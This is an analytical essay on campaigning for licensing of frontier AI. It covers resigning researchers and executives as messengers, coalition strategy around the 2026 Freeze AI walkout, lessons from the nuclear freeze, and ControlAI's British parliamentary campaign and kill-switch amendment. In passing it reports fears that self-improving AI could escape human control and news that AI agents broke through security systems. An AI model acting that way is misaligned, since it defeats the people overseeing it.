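People can't check most claims about advanced AI themselves, so they judge the person making them. Campaigners therefore usually choose scientists to make the case. PauseAI tells volunteers to defer to experts, because a listener's first reaction to talk of extinction is to dismiss it as crazy. Geoffrey Hinton is especially useful to campaigners because he won a Nobel Prize and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. But knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on licensing law, and opponents can usually find a distinguished scientist who disagrees.

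Some departing employees have given up money to speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. He thought that systems able to act on their own, and later ones able to improve themselves, could escape human control. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares in a company whose value was rising fast.

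American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements they would normally exclude, on the ground that people rarely say things that damage themselves unless they believe them. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a sincere person is to make the statement than an insincere one. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a speaker believes in the danger. If sincere researchers are twenty times as likely as insincere ones to resign and warn the public, a resignation moves the odds to 5 to 1, or 83%. If sincere executives are only twice as likely as insincere ones to call for regulation, an executive's call moves the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%.

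These numbers are invented, and they measure only sincerity. Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong. A large company also employs thousands of people, and newspapers report much more on the one who resigns in alarm than on those who stay because they think the work is safe. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger stayed, and he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Employees' testimony is most valuable on things outsiders can't see, such as a skipped test or an ignored warning. Coxon's best-known warning was a forecast, and insiders have a smaller advantage in forecasting.

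Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also agreed with the essay. This seemed striking, because men who make their money from AI were asking for less of it, or at least for slower development.

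Opponents doubt that calling for a slowdown was against the AI companies' interest. Donald Trump rejected new guardrails that month on the ground that they would benefit China. He also called the danger a "hoax", which implies that people who warn of it are either lying or fooled. Chinese officials, however, described Amodei's proposal as an American attempt to contain China's AI development and keep the United States ahead, according to Social Europe. A joint slowdown by the leading companies would also preserve their lead, which feeds the suspicion of regulatory capture.

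Warnings can also be good for business, because a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, and investors have continued to give Anthropic money. This doesn't show that he is insincere, but it does make his words alone weak evidence, much like the executive's call in the example above.

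Actions a company takes before its rivals have to do the same are better evidence. Anthropic's commitment on evaluators is some evidence, though letting outsiders watch is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. A chief executive would be a far more persuasive messenger after supporting a specific licensing bill, including the clause that let officials refuse the company's next model, or after stopping a profitable project without waiting for competitors.

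Even this unusual run of warnings had little visible effect on opinion. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 36% in August and 39% by 20 September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. With polls of this size, that rise could be chance. Yet 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, so most people had heard about the warnings. They may have already agreed, or they may not have trusted the companies. In the same poll, 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, which makes a company leader a risky choice as the public face of a licensing campaign. It is probably more useful to quote such a leader when an opponent claims that only people ignorant of the technology want to control it.

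## Choosing allies

A campaign for licensing needs allies because few people worry about advanced AI above everything else, and most organised groups that dislike AI do so for other reasons. The campaign can rely on a small network of experts instead of those groups, encourage separate groups that each press one narrow issue, or try to unite everyone in a broad popular movement. Allies bring their own demands as well as their members, so this choice affects what the campaign ends up asking for.

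### Three kinds of coalition

Experts have had the most influence on law so far. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. A few dozen specialists can also quickly drop a request when the technology makes it pointless. But they can't deliver votes, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a fairly mild bill that required safety plans and yearly audits for the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The law he signed a year later did not require audits.

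Narrow groups each represent one constituency. Encode, a youth organisation, has worked on laws against sexual images of children. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, gathered around 800 artists, writers and musicians to protest against the use of their work to train AI, according to The News International's *Artists launch ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ campaign against AI use*. Politicians can easily see whom such a group represents, but no existing constituency advocates frontier licences. The artists ask for "licensing", but they mean that AI companies should pay for copyrighted work, which would not restrict what models a company could train once it had paid.

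A broad movement puts many such constituencies behind one slogan. It could frighten legislators more than the other designs, but critics think its members would soon forget its original demand.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that funders and policy groups should have no part in building such a movement. Most people who want AI regulated aren't thinking about losing control of it, so organisers would have to recruit them with very simple claims and by appealing to fears about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. People who join a movement also commit themselves to its specific requests, so if the leaders later change one, members may feel betrayed and the movement may split.

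AI safety groups have to change their requests often, because nobody yet knows which policies will work. That depends on how good Chinese models are, how developers divide their computing power between training models and running them, and which stage of training produces the gains. Leicht thinks a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a threshold of 10^25 operations, would already have an unworkable demand. His example of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different motives behind one goal, but the party UKIP couldn't redirect them to another cause afterwards.

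Campaigners can change what they ask for more easily if they have a public measure of success. Road-safety groups could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Campaigners trying to reduce the risk of extinction from AI have no such measure, because nobody can observe a fall in that risk.

Leicht therefore expects related causes to take over the movement. Hostility to big companies or worry about the environment would give members something concrete to demand, and he expects the 2028 election to favour populists. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with any law that sounded tough on AI.

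Leicht also thinks that a sponsored movement would spoil support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed ban on state AI laws. He attributes this to their belief that the opposition was genuine, including on the right, where Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced it. If AI safety donors had been paying to organise those conservatives, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured. A senator hardly needs the votes of 5,000 activists but may see the activists as a sign of what many other people think, unless the senator learns that someone recruited and placed them.

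The public knows little about AI safety, so it would judge the whole field, including its experts, by the most visible protesters. Shared donors would make the connection easy to prove. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when people can tell the two apart, and he doubts the public could here. He would rather fund a mixture of narrow groups like Encode, which are harder to take over. Because these groups don't look like AI safety groups, their mistakes don't discredit the experts.

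### What movement builders reply

Writing for PauseAI, da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that many legislators already find the case convincing and lack only a reason to act on it. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's conference in Brussels that she agreed with the group but needed more public support. Voters can supply that support by writing letters. The letters don't have to be eloquent, because policy experts make the argument and the letters are there to show how many voters will remember it at the next election.

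PauseAI deals with the problem of changing requests by dividing the work. A movement can't rally behind a set of carefully hedged options, so it needs "one clear, defensible demand", and other organisations can write the detailed policy. To avoid being taken over, PauseAI binds its national chapters to a charter and a code of conduct, supplies approved training material, and can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. It also keeps its distance from people who are simply against AI.

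These precautions are sensible, but they concede much to Leicht. PauseAI avoids a takeover partly by turning away many people who could make it large. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and it calls its 300-person London march the largest AI safety protest up to then.

Other advocates would accept more risk. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. He thinks the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with constituencies that can contribute their own. When McCoy spoke, the industry's main political fund, Leading the Future, had reported raising more than $75 million. Leicht conceded to Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution to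 it.

Some research also supports the idea of drawing on other groups' members. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but those who went tended to have friends who were going and some experience of organising. Unions and churches already have such ties, while a new AI group has to create them.

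Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement can contain very different groups because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Groups worried about AI haven't agreed on a comparable goal. It might help to follow PauseAI US (a separate organisation from PauseAI), which accepts people with any reason for concern, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. But somebody who joined because of a data centre's water use may leave if the company builds it elsewhere.

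### The Freeze AI walkout

The largest test of a broad coalition so far took place on Tuesday 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded that August, called on people to leave work and classes that day under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partners the week before, and the group soon added four more. The partners included National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Food & Water Watch. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race, were mainly concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

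Organisers wanted to freeze AI development until the public had a say in how companies build and use AI, a share of the economic benefits, and protection from catastrophic risks. These match Irreplaceable's three aims of "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". Only the slowdown has much to do with licensing, and nobody specified how to tell when the public had enough of a say for the freeze to end.

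The demand also changed as it reached the public. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* drew on information from Irreplaceable itself and gives the full demand in its body, but its headline mentions only a freeze on data center development. Elsewhere, local partners put their own concerns first, as in WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*, Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* and Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

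| Place | Who spoke | What they wanted most | Would frontier licensing provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Irreplaceable and Stop the AI Race | A freeze while Congress and the public set limits | Partly |
| Tallahassee | Students with Dream Defenders | Protection from AI surveillance | No |
| Denver | Local organiser | A statewide moratorium and rules for data centres | No |
| Boston | President of the state teachers' union | "Educators, not ed-tech" | No |

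Leicht's prediction about neighbouring causes therefore looks right as far as the message goes. It's less clear that those causes took anything over, since Irreplaceable invited them from the start and its founders came from several of them. Some partners' causes will soon compete with the freeze for volunteers. Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers* advertises anti-data-centre protests in at least 30 countries on 23 and 24 January, organised by climate campaigners, trade unionists and technology workers.

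Turnout was modest where reporters counted it. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) put the crowd at about two dozen, at one of many actions across 50 cities and campuses. Irreplaceable had been recruiting organisers for walkouts at more than 100 colleges. In November about 150 people came to the same headquarters to ask for a treaty between the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, which cites the news agency AFP. That protest was on a Saturday, which is easier for people with jobs, but the comparison still doesn't support McCoy's view that talk of extinction keeps crowds small.

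Nearly 200 students walked out of a single arts school in New Haven because it had used AI to make a poster of one of them. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) describes how two students first planned a petition and then the walkout. The students were protesting something their own school had done and could stop doing, and a licensing campaign would have trouble offering anything so immediate.

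The timetable in Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* suggests that the coalition hasn't yet decided what it wants. The group plans to recruit in 2026, agree on a federal agenda with its partners in 2027, press candidates in 2028, and get a new president to act in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. Those dates are realistic given Trump's veto. But the partners were marching for a freeze "now" a year before they were due to agree on an agenda, and the plan promises rules rather than a freeze.

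Irreplaceable's December campaign has a clearer demand, which is to halt all frontier development. Its budget is at least a million dollars, more than PauseAI had spent in three years. The campaign is too new to have results. If partners repeat its demand in their own publicity, it will have fixed the main fault of the October effort.

Leicht's point about dated requests has held up less well. The general demand for a pause has lasted through three years of rapid technical change and is now in a bill. However, the bill uses the 10^25 threshold that he called unworkable in 2025, so he may still be right about technical details.

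### Left, right, unions and churches

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, so even if they all support a licensing bill, it will need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end a filibuster. None of Irreplaceable's 22 partners in October was obviously a conservative or religious organisation. It plans to bring in faith leaders in 2027, but by then Republicans may already see the freeze as a Democratic cause.

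The Future of Life Institute has tried harder to cross party lines. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes a private meeting of about 90 political and community leaders in New Orleans in January. Bannon signed the declaration that followed, as did the Progressive Democrats of America, a national teachers' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration calls for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Left and right can agree on these measures more easily than on a new federal agency with the power to refuse a licence.

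The 2025 Senate vote had a similar advantage, because conservatives and progressives could block the measure without agreeing on what should replace it. A licensing coalition has to agree at least on who issues the licences, and many conservatives distrust federal agencies about as much as they distrust technology companies. Opposition to a federal ban on state laws is therefore weak evidence that the same people would support a federal licence.

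Unions have members, money and bargaining experience, which AI safety groups mostly lack. But unions also have a duty to their members, and an employer or legislator can meet those members' demands without restricting frontier models. A nurses' union might reasonably settle for rules on staffing, and an actors' union for payment when a studio copies its members' voices. A campaign should ask a union early what it would do if offered such a deal.

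Churches have fewer opportunities to make side deals, and their congregations include people from both parties. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI and human dignity, so Catholic groups, at least, have a text to start from. But a congregation concerned about human dignity may oppose companion chatbots well before it supports licensing training runs.

### The price of association

Leicht expected an accusation of astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one, and it came within weeks of Irreplaceable's launch. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reported that the group was paying student organisers $2,000 a week, each to cover about a dozen campuses. It also reported that Irreplaceable named no donors and that one of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of human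 extinction from AI. Protos covers cryptocurrency and is hostile to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work.

Paying organisers isn't astroturfing by itself, since unions have done it for a century. National Nurses United has real members, and the students in Florida were plainly speaking for themselves. The charge is stronger when it concerns the undisclosed donors. Irreplaceable tells supporters that theirs is a "people-powered movement", and a supporter who later learns that a few rich people paid for it may feel misled. Pull the Plug, a British group of about 300 that disrupts industry events, has the same weakness, because its organisers admit to having an anonymous donor from the technology industry, according to srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, which relays a Guardian report.

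Spending a lot of money on a campaign is safer if the campaign discloses it at the outset. When the Future of Life Institute launched its AI regulation campaign, it announced that it might spend up to $8 million and named the five states where it would begin (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Critics still attacked the institute, but they couldn't claim to have exposed hidden spending.

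Openness won't stop every attack. The Washington Free Beacon's *China-Tied Socialist Group Boosted ‘Citizen’ Coalition That Blocked ‘Racist’ Data Center* connects residents' groups in Georgia to a donor based in China through a socialist party that had promoted their videos and helped organise their protests. The Free Beacon is a conservative outlet, and its article doesn't show that the residents took the donor's money or shared his aims. An opponent can make a similar claim about any coalition with enough partners, so a campaign should know who is helping its local groups before a reporter asks.

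So far, the accusations haven't visibly led legislators to discount public concern about AI, which Leicht feared would happen. Most voters have probably never heard of Irreplaceable. But a legislator who wants an excuse to vote against a bill could still cite the accusations.

Violence is a greater danger. After the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a document with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", but many people on social media cheered it.

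PauseAI banned illegal activity and lost some members over the rule. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes how two people who met through PauseAI founded another group, Stop AI, because they wanted to use civil disobedience. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat that a senior member of Stop AI had purportedly made. Both groups condemned violence at the time. A strict rule protects the group that adopts it, but people who dislike the rule can go elsewhere, and the public may not notice that they left.

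A little over two weeks after the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to work on public engagement, clips came out in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. The Center parted ways with him, and he said he regretted the language. The Center might have avoided this by listening to the podcast before hiring him.

Transformer argues that organising reduces violence by giving angry people something lawful to do, and points out that decades of climate activism haven't led to comparable attacks on oil executives. That may be true on average, but the man accused of attacking Altman's house had found a peaceful organisation and talked to its members, which evidently wasn't enough.

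There is also little sign that the attack discredited AI safety experts. Three months later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the letter on pacing AI, and by September Congress had its first bill to ban superintelligence. PauseAI's sign-ups quadrupled after news in August and September that AI agents had broken through security systems, and it gained 681 volunteers in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. Those events were so much larger than the April attack that they may have hidden any damage it did. A second attack, or one that killed somebody, could have a very different effect.

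### What the nuclear freeze won

Irreplaceable tells its supporters that after a million people filled Central Park in 1982, "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The rally was part of a movement that began in 1980 with a four-page paper by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Forsberg believed that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because the arguments were technical and only one side would have to give something up. Her proposal was easy to explain and applied to both countries, so opponents could not fairly call it surrender.

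The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an extract from a book in favour of stopping the AI industry, describes the nuclear freeze campaign from the movement's side. Local activists put the freeze on the ballot in three Massachusetts state senate districts in 1980. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later ballot measures covered about a third of the American electorate, and nearly all of them passed. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched in New York, then the largest protest in American history. Supporters of the freeze included Catholic bishops, labour unions, retired admirals, advocates of balanced budgets and at least 70% of the public.

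Congress was harder to persuade. The House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 to 202 in August 1982, then passed a non-binding one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside that autumn. Every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, but Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever adopted it.

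The movement's effect on later events has long been disputed. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles, and the two countries' arsenals eventually shrank by more than 80%. The historian Henry Maar, on whom The Nation relies, gives part of the credit to public pressure. Reagan's national security adviser wrote that the activists had the administration's attention and that this should stay secret. In April 1982 Reagan told protesters on the radio that he was with them, and that nobody could win a nuclear war.

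Critics thought the freeze was a bad idea and that its failure helped. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's judgement that it was an idea of "unmatched strategic vacuity". The Soviet Union had already deployed new medium-range missiles that could reach Western Europe, and a freeze would have left them there while stopping NATO from deploying its own. On this view, Moscow agreed to the 1987 treaty because it wanted NATO's missiles removed.

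Supporters can reply that Gorbachev mattered more than the missiles, and that a president under less public pressure might not have compromised with him. The evidence supports a modest version of their claim. The movement changed how Reagan talked about nuclear war and probably made him more eager to negotiate. But the treaty came years after the marches had died down, and most of the cuts followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, so the movement can't account for the whole 80% cut.

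The people copying the nuclear freeze campaign have left out some of what made it popular. The first line of Forsberg's demand covered both superpowers. The conditions for the October walkout didn't mention other countries, which makes it easy for opponents to say that China would win. Stop the AI Race is closer to the original because it calls for a treaty. The freeze campaign's ballot wins might be fairly easy to repeat, since voters have already passed dozens of measures against data centres.

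Randy Kehler, who first put the nuclear freeze on a ballot, came to regret his alliance with politicians who had joined only to express their dislike of Reagan. The freeze had won in Republican districts, but by 1984 it had become a Democratic cause, and it lost when the Democrats lost that year's presidential election. An AI campaign faces the same temptation to ally with politicians who only want to oppose the president, because Trump is the main obstacle and many potential allies already oppose him for other reasons.

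### Terms that hold a coalition together

The British campaign against the slave trade had a narrow shared aim. Many of its members wanted to end slavery itself, but the committee they founded in 1787 asked Parliament only to abolish the trade. The members kept to that one request for twenty years, until Parliament granted it in 1807. Freeing the people already enslaved took almost three more decades. That delay was terrible for them, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long either.

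A licensing coalition could do something similar with a one-sentence text: "No company may train or release the most powerful AI models without a licence from a public regulator." Partners would sign only that sentence. They could disagree about everything else, including why the licence is needed, and none would speak for the others on those subjects. A teachers' union, for example, could keep campaigning against classroom software without involving a church that had also signed.

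The sentence deliberately contains no number because, as Leicht rightly says, thresholds go out of date. The partners should let a small technical group propose the current figure and publish its reasons, so that members don't have to campaign for a threshold of 10^25 and later explain why they changed their minds. Changing the sentence itself should require the consent of most partners.

The coalition also needs a rule for side deals. If Congress offers to protect households from the cost of data centres' electricity, the environmental groups will want to accept, and the coalition can't reasonably forbid it. But it can ask them to promise not to drop the demand for licensing in exchange, and not to describe the deal as meeting the coalition's shared demand. A group that refuses may still be a useful ally for a single march.

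Coalition partners should publish their large donors and any staff who also work for another group in the field. They should agree in advance on who will speak for the coalition within hours of a violent act, and on how to remove a partner that excuses one. PauseAI's revocable licence to use its name is a good model, because it lets the central group stop others from using the name rather than only complain about how they use it.

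After each event, the coalition can check whether the terms are working by counting how many local headlines and photographed placards mention the shared demand. This would have taken an afternoon in October, and the headline from Howard University would have been an early warning.

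## Persuading legislators and measuring the result

However many allies it has, a campaign has to persuade legislators, because only they can table an amendment or vote for it. ControlAI has made the best-documented attempt to persuade them to support strict AI laws. In December 2024 its staff began approaching members of the British parliament and of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, almost always without an introduction. The group has since published enough figures for others to check, and its supporters have tried twice to change the law.

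### From first email to amendment

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes a strategy of writing policies, including licensing, that would prevent superintelligence, then putting them to everyone with a role in the democratic process and asking each person to take a position. lgonza, who co-wrote an Effective Altruism Forum evaluation of the British campaign, divides the work with legislators into five steps.

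1. Staff write to a legislator they have never met and ask for a meeting.
2. An adviser briefs the legislator, usually one to one, on the risk of extinction and on what the law could do about it. This follows Alfour's theory that most legislators are uninformed rather than opposed.
3. The adviser asks the legislator to sign a short statement.
4. ControlAI encourages signatories to say the same thing publicly in their own words, for example in a newspaper article.
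5. Supporters use parliamentary procedure, by securing a debate, tabling an amendment or introducing a bill.

Each step is a slightly bigger commitment for the legislator than the one before, which is roughly the opposite of the "door-in-the-face" technique, where the large request comes first. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the gradual approach in 1966 and found that Californian householders who had agreed to a trivial request about safe driving were later much more willing to put a large, ugly sign in their gardens. Legislators have whips and ministers to worry about, so the later steps may be much harder for them.

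The statement itself is mild. It mentions the experts' warning about extinction and adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Its only request is that the UK deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a ban or a licence, and compulsory audits would satisfy the request. The promise comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do what the party promised.

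### Who has signed

By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 legislators had signed. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings. According to lgonza, 48.5% of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. In the campaign's first three months, the rate had been a little over one in three.

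If there were about 160 meetings, each with a different person who had not yet signed, a conversion rate of 48.5% gives 78 signatures. The other 47 people must have signed without a meeting or before theirs began. ControlAI estimates that emails from its British subscribers, more than 10,000 of them, brought in only five to ten. The rest may have answered a staff email or followed a colleague, which would be good news for the campaign because recruiting people this way takes little effort. So the conversion rate covers only some of the signatures. It also leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation, and people who agree to discuss extinction are probably easier to persuade than people who don't.

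The total seems to have changed little since May. Sobel, the Labour MP who has done most for the campaign in parliament, was still writing of "over 125 parliamentarians" after a new government under Andy Burnham took office. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a ban. If they had all signed the earlier statement, about three-quarters of its Westminster signatories had moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. Some were probably new recruits, alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in or Jacob Coxon's resignation. Either way, this number is more informative than the total, because these lawmakers were asking for something the government had refused, which takes more nerve than asking it to keep a promise.

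### Was the campaign unusually efficient?

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. One way to check this is to divide each campaign's signatures by the staff time it spent on parliament:

signatories per staff-year = signatories ÷ (parliamentary staff × years)

For ControlAI this is 125 ÷ (3 × 1.33), or about 31. Zero Hour, a small group that has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020, had 246 signatories after about five and a half years with one or two parliamentary staff, which gives 22 to 45. The table adds two more of the evaluators' comparisons and a separate count for MPs, which assumes that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters are MPs.

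| Campaign | Length | Parliamentary staff | Signatories | Per staff-year | MPs only | MPs per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | about 3 | 125 | 31 | about 46 | 12 |
| Zero Hour | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 246 | 22–45 | 192 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge (for an EU referendum) | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 412 | 6–12 | 412 | 6–12 |

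ControlAI's result is good but not exceptional. It signed up legislators about twice as fast as Zero Hour, at 94 a year compared with 45, but most of that lead comes from peers and devolved legislators. ControlAI and Zero Hour each gained about 35 MPs a year, and Zero Hour did it with fewer paid staff. The Big Ask comes last on this measure but is the only one of the four that led directly to the law it wanted, so the measure is a poor guide to what a donor should fund.

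The evaluators' best argument for ControlAI is that its issue was new. When ControlAI started, the evaluators could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Zero Hour started after parliament had passed a climate law, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency, and its staff rarely had to explain what climate change was. But novelty also has advantages. In early 2025 no British party had a settled position on superintelligence, so MPs could sign without defying their party, and few lobbyists were asking them not to.

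Zero Hour asks for a stronger commitment than ControlAI does. The evaluators rate both requests as "high", but their example of a high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation. Zero Hour's supporters do that, while ControlAI's signatories endorsed three general paragraphs.

Legislators who have declared support for a named bill may still abandon it under pressure from party managers. In January 2025, MPs voted by 120 to 7 to adjourn the debate on the Climate and Nature Bill, which effectively ended its chances, although well over a hundred MPs had declared their support for it at some point. A campaign can use legislators' signatures to decide whom to approach next, but they are weak evidence of how those legislators will vote.

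The evaluators also disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on the draft. The evaluators chose the comparisons, and they recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and others can redo the calculations from the published table. An evaluator without these ties might have put more weight on the count of MPs.

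### Access to ministers

British ministers control most of parliament's timetable, and their party usually votes with them. Labour holds about 405 of the 650 seats in the Commons. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records a November vote in which all 275 Labour MPs who took part voted the same way. A campaign supported by 46 MPs but no minister can embarrass such a government but can't outvote it.

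AI companies have concentrated on ministers. lgonza went through official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025 and counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers at the science and technology department, which leads on AI, held 314 such meetings with industry and none with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind met the department's ministers 37 times, compared with 28 meetings for all the non-industry groups combined.

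The ratio of 530 to one exaggerates the imbalance, because it compares an entire industry with a single group. More than 50 organisations shared those meetings, an average of about ten each. Some of the meetings must have been about data centres or jobs rather than regulation, and ministers have good reasons to talk to companies that want to invest. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office. Still, ten meetings are far more than one, and the department's 28 meetings with all non-industry groups suggest that others outside the industry also had little access. A campaign that measures itself by backbench signatures won't notice this problem, because its totals can keep rising while ministers hear mostly from its opponents.

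Members of Congress write more of their own legislation and defy their leaders more often than British MPs do, so briefing them individually might achieve more. By May, an American campaign had used the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff to meet 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. It is too early to tell whether those meetings will produce votes.

### The kill switch amendment

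The first legislative test was New Clause 12, which Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help and tabled in March 2026 as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It won cross-party support from eleven MPs, including the Labour left-winger John McDonnell and the Conservatives George Freeman and Desmond Swayne, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

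NC12 would have allowed the government to take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) has the full text. Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. They would have had to report to parliament within seven days, and the operator could have gone to the High Court. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

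Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told supporters that the clause would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, but it covered only systems already available to many people in the country or to essential services, and only after a network had come to harm. A company could have trained a dangerous model in private without triggering the power, so NC12 was an emergency measure that fell well short of licensing.

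The Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments on 16 June 2026, and Sobel spoke. MPs voted on three of the amendments and rejected them all. NC12 is not among the votes listed in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and it lapsed without one when the bill passed its third reading the same day. A proposal for a strategy on foreign technology, which its sponsor said had support across the House, lost by 255 to 77. NC12 would very probably have lost too, but a vote would have shown how many of ControlAI's 46 or so MPs were prepared to oppose the government.

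*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers, including the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, revived the idea in September. The government rejected it within days. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports the government's reason that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it were still available elsewhere. This is a fair objection to a switch that only cuts off British users, but a weaker one to NC12, which was partly about attacks launched from British data centres.

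On 19 October ministers tabled their own amendment, which contains no shutdown power. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

### Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, had helped ControlAI draft it. The bill would ban superintelligence, require the government to monitor and restrict the "precursors" that could lead to it, and commit Britain to seeking an international prohibition.

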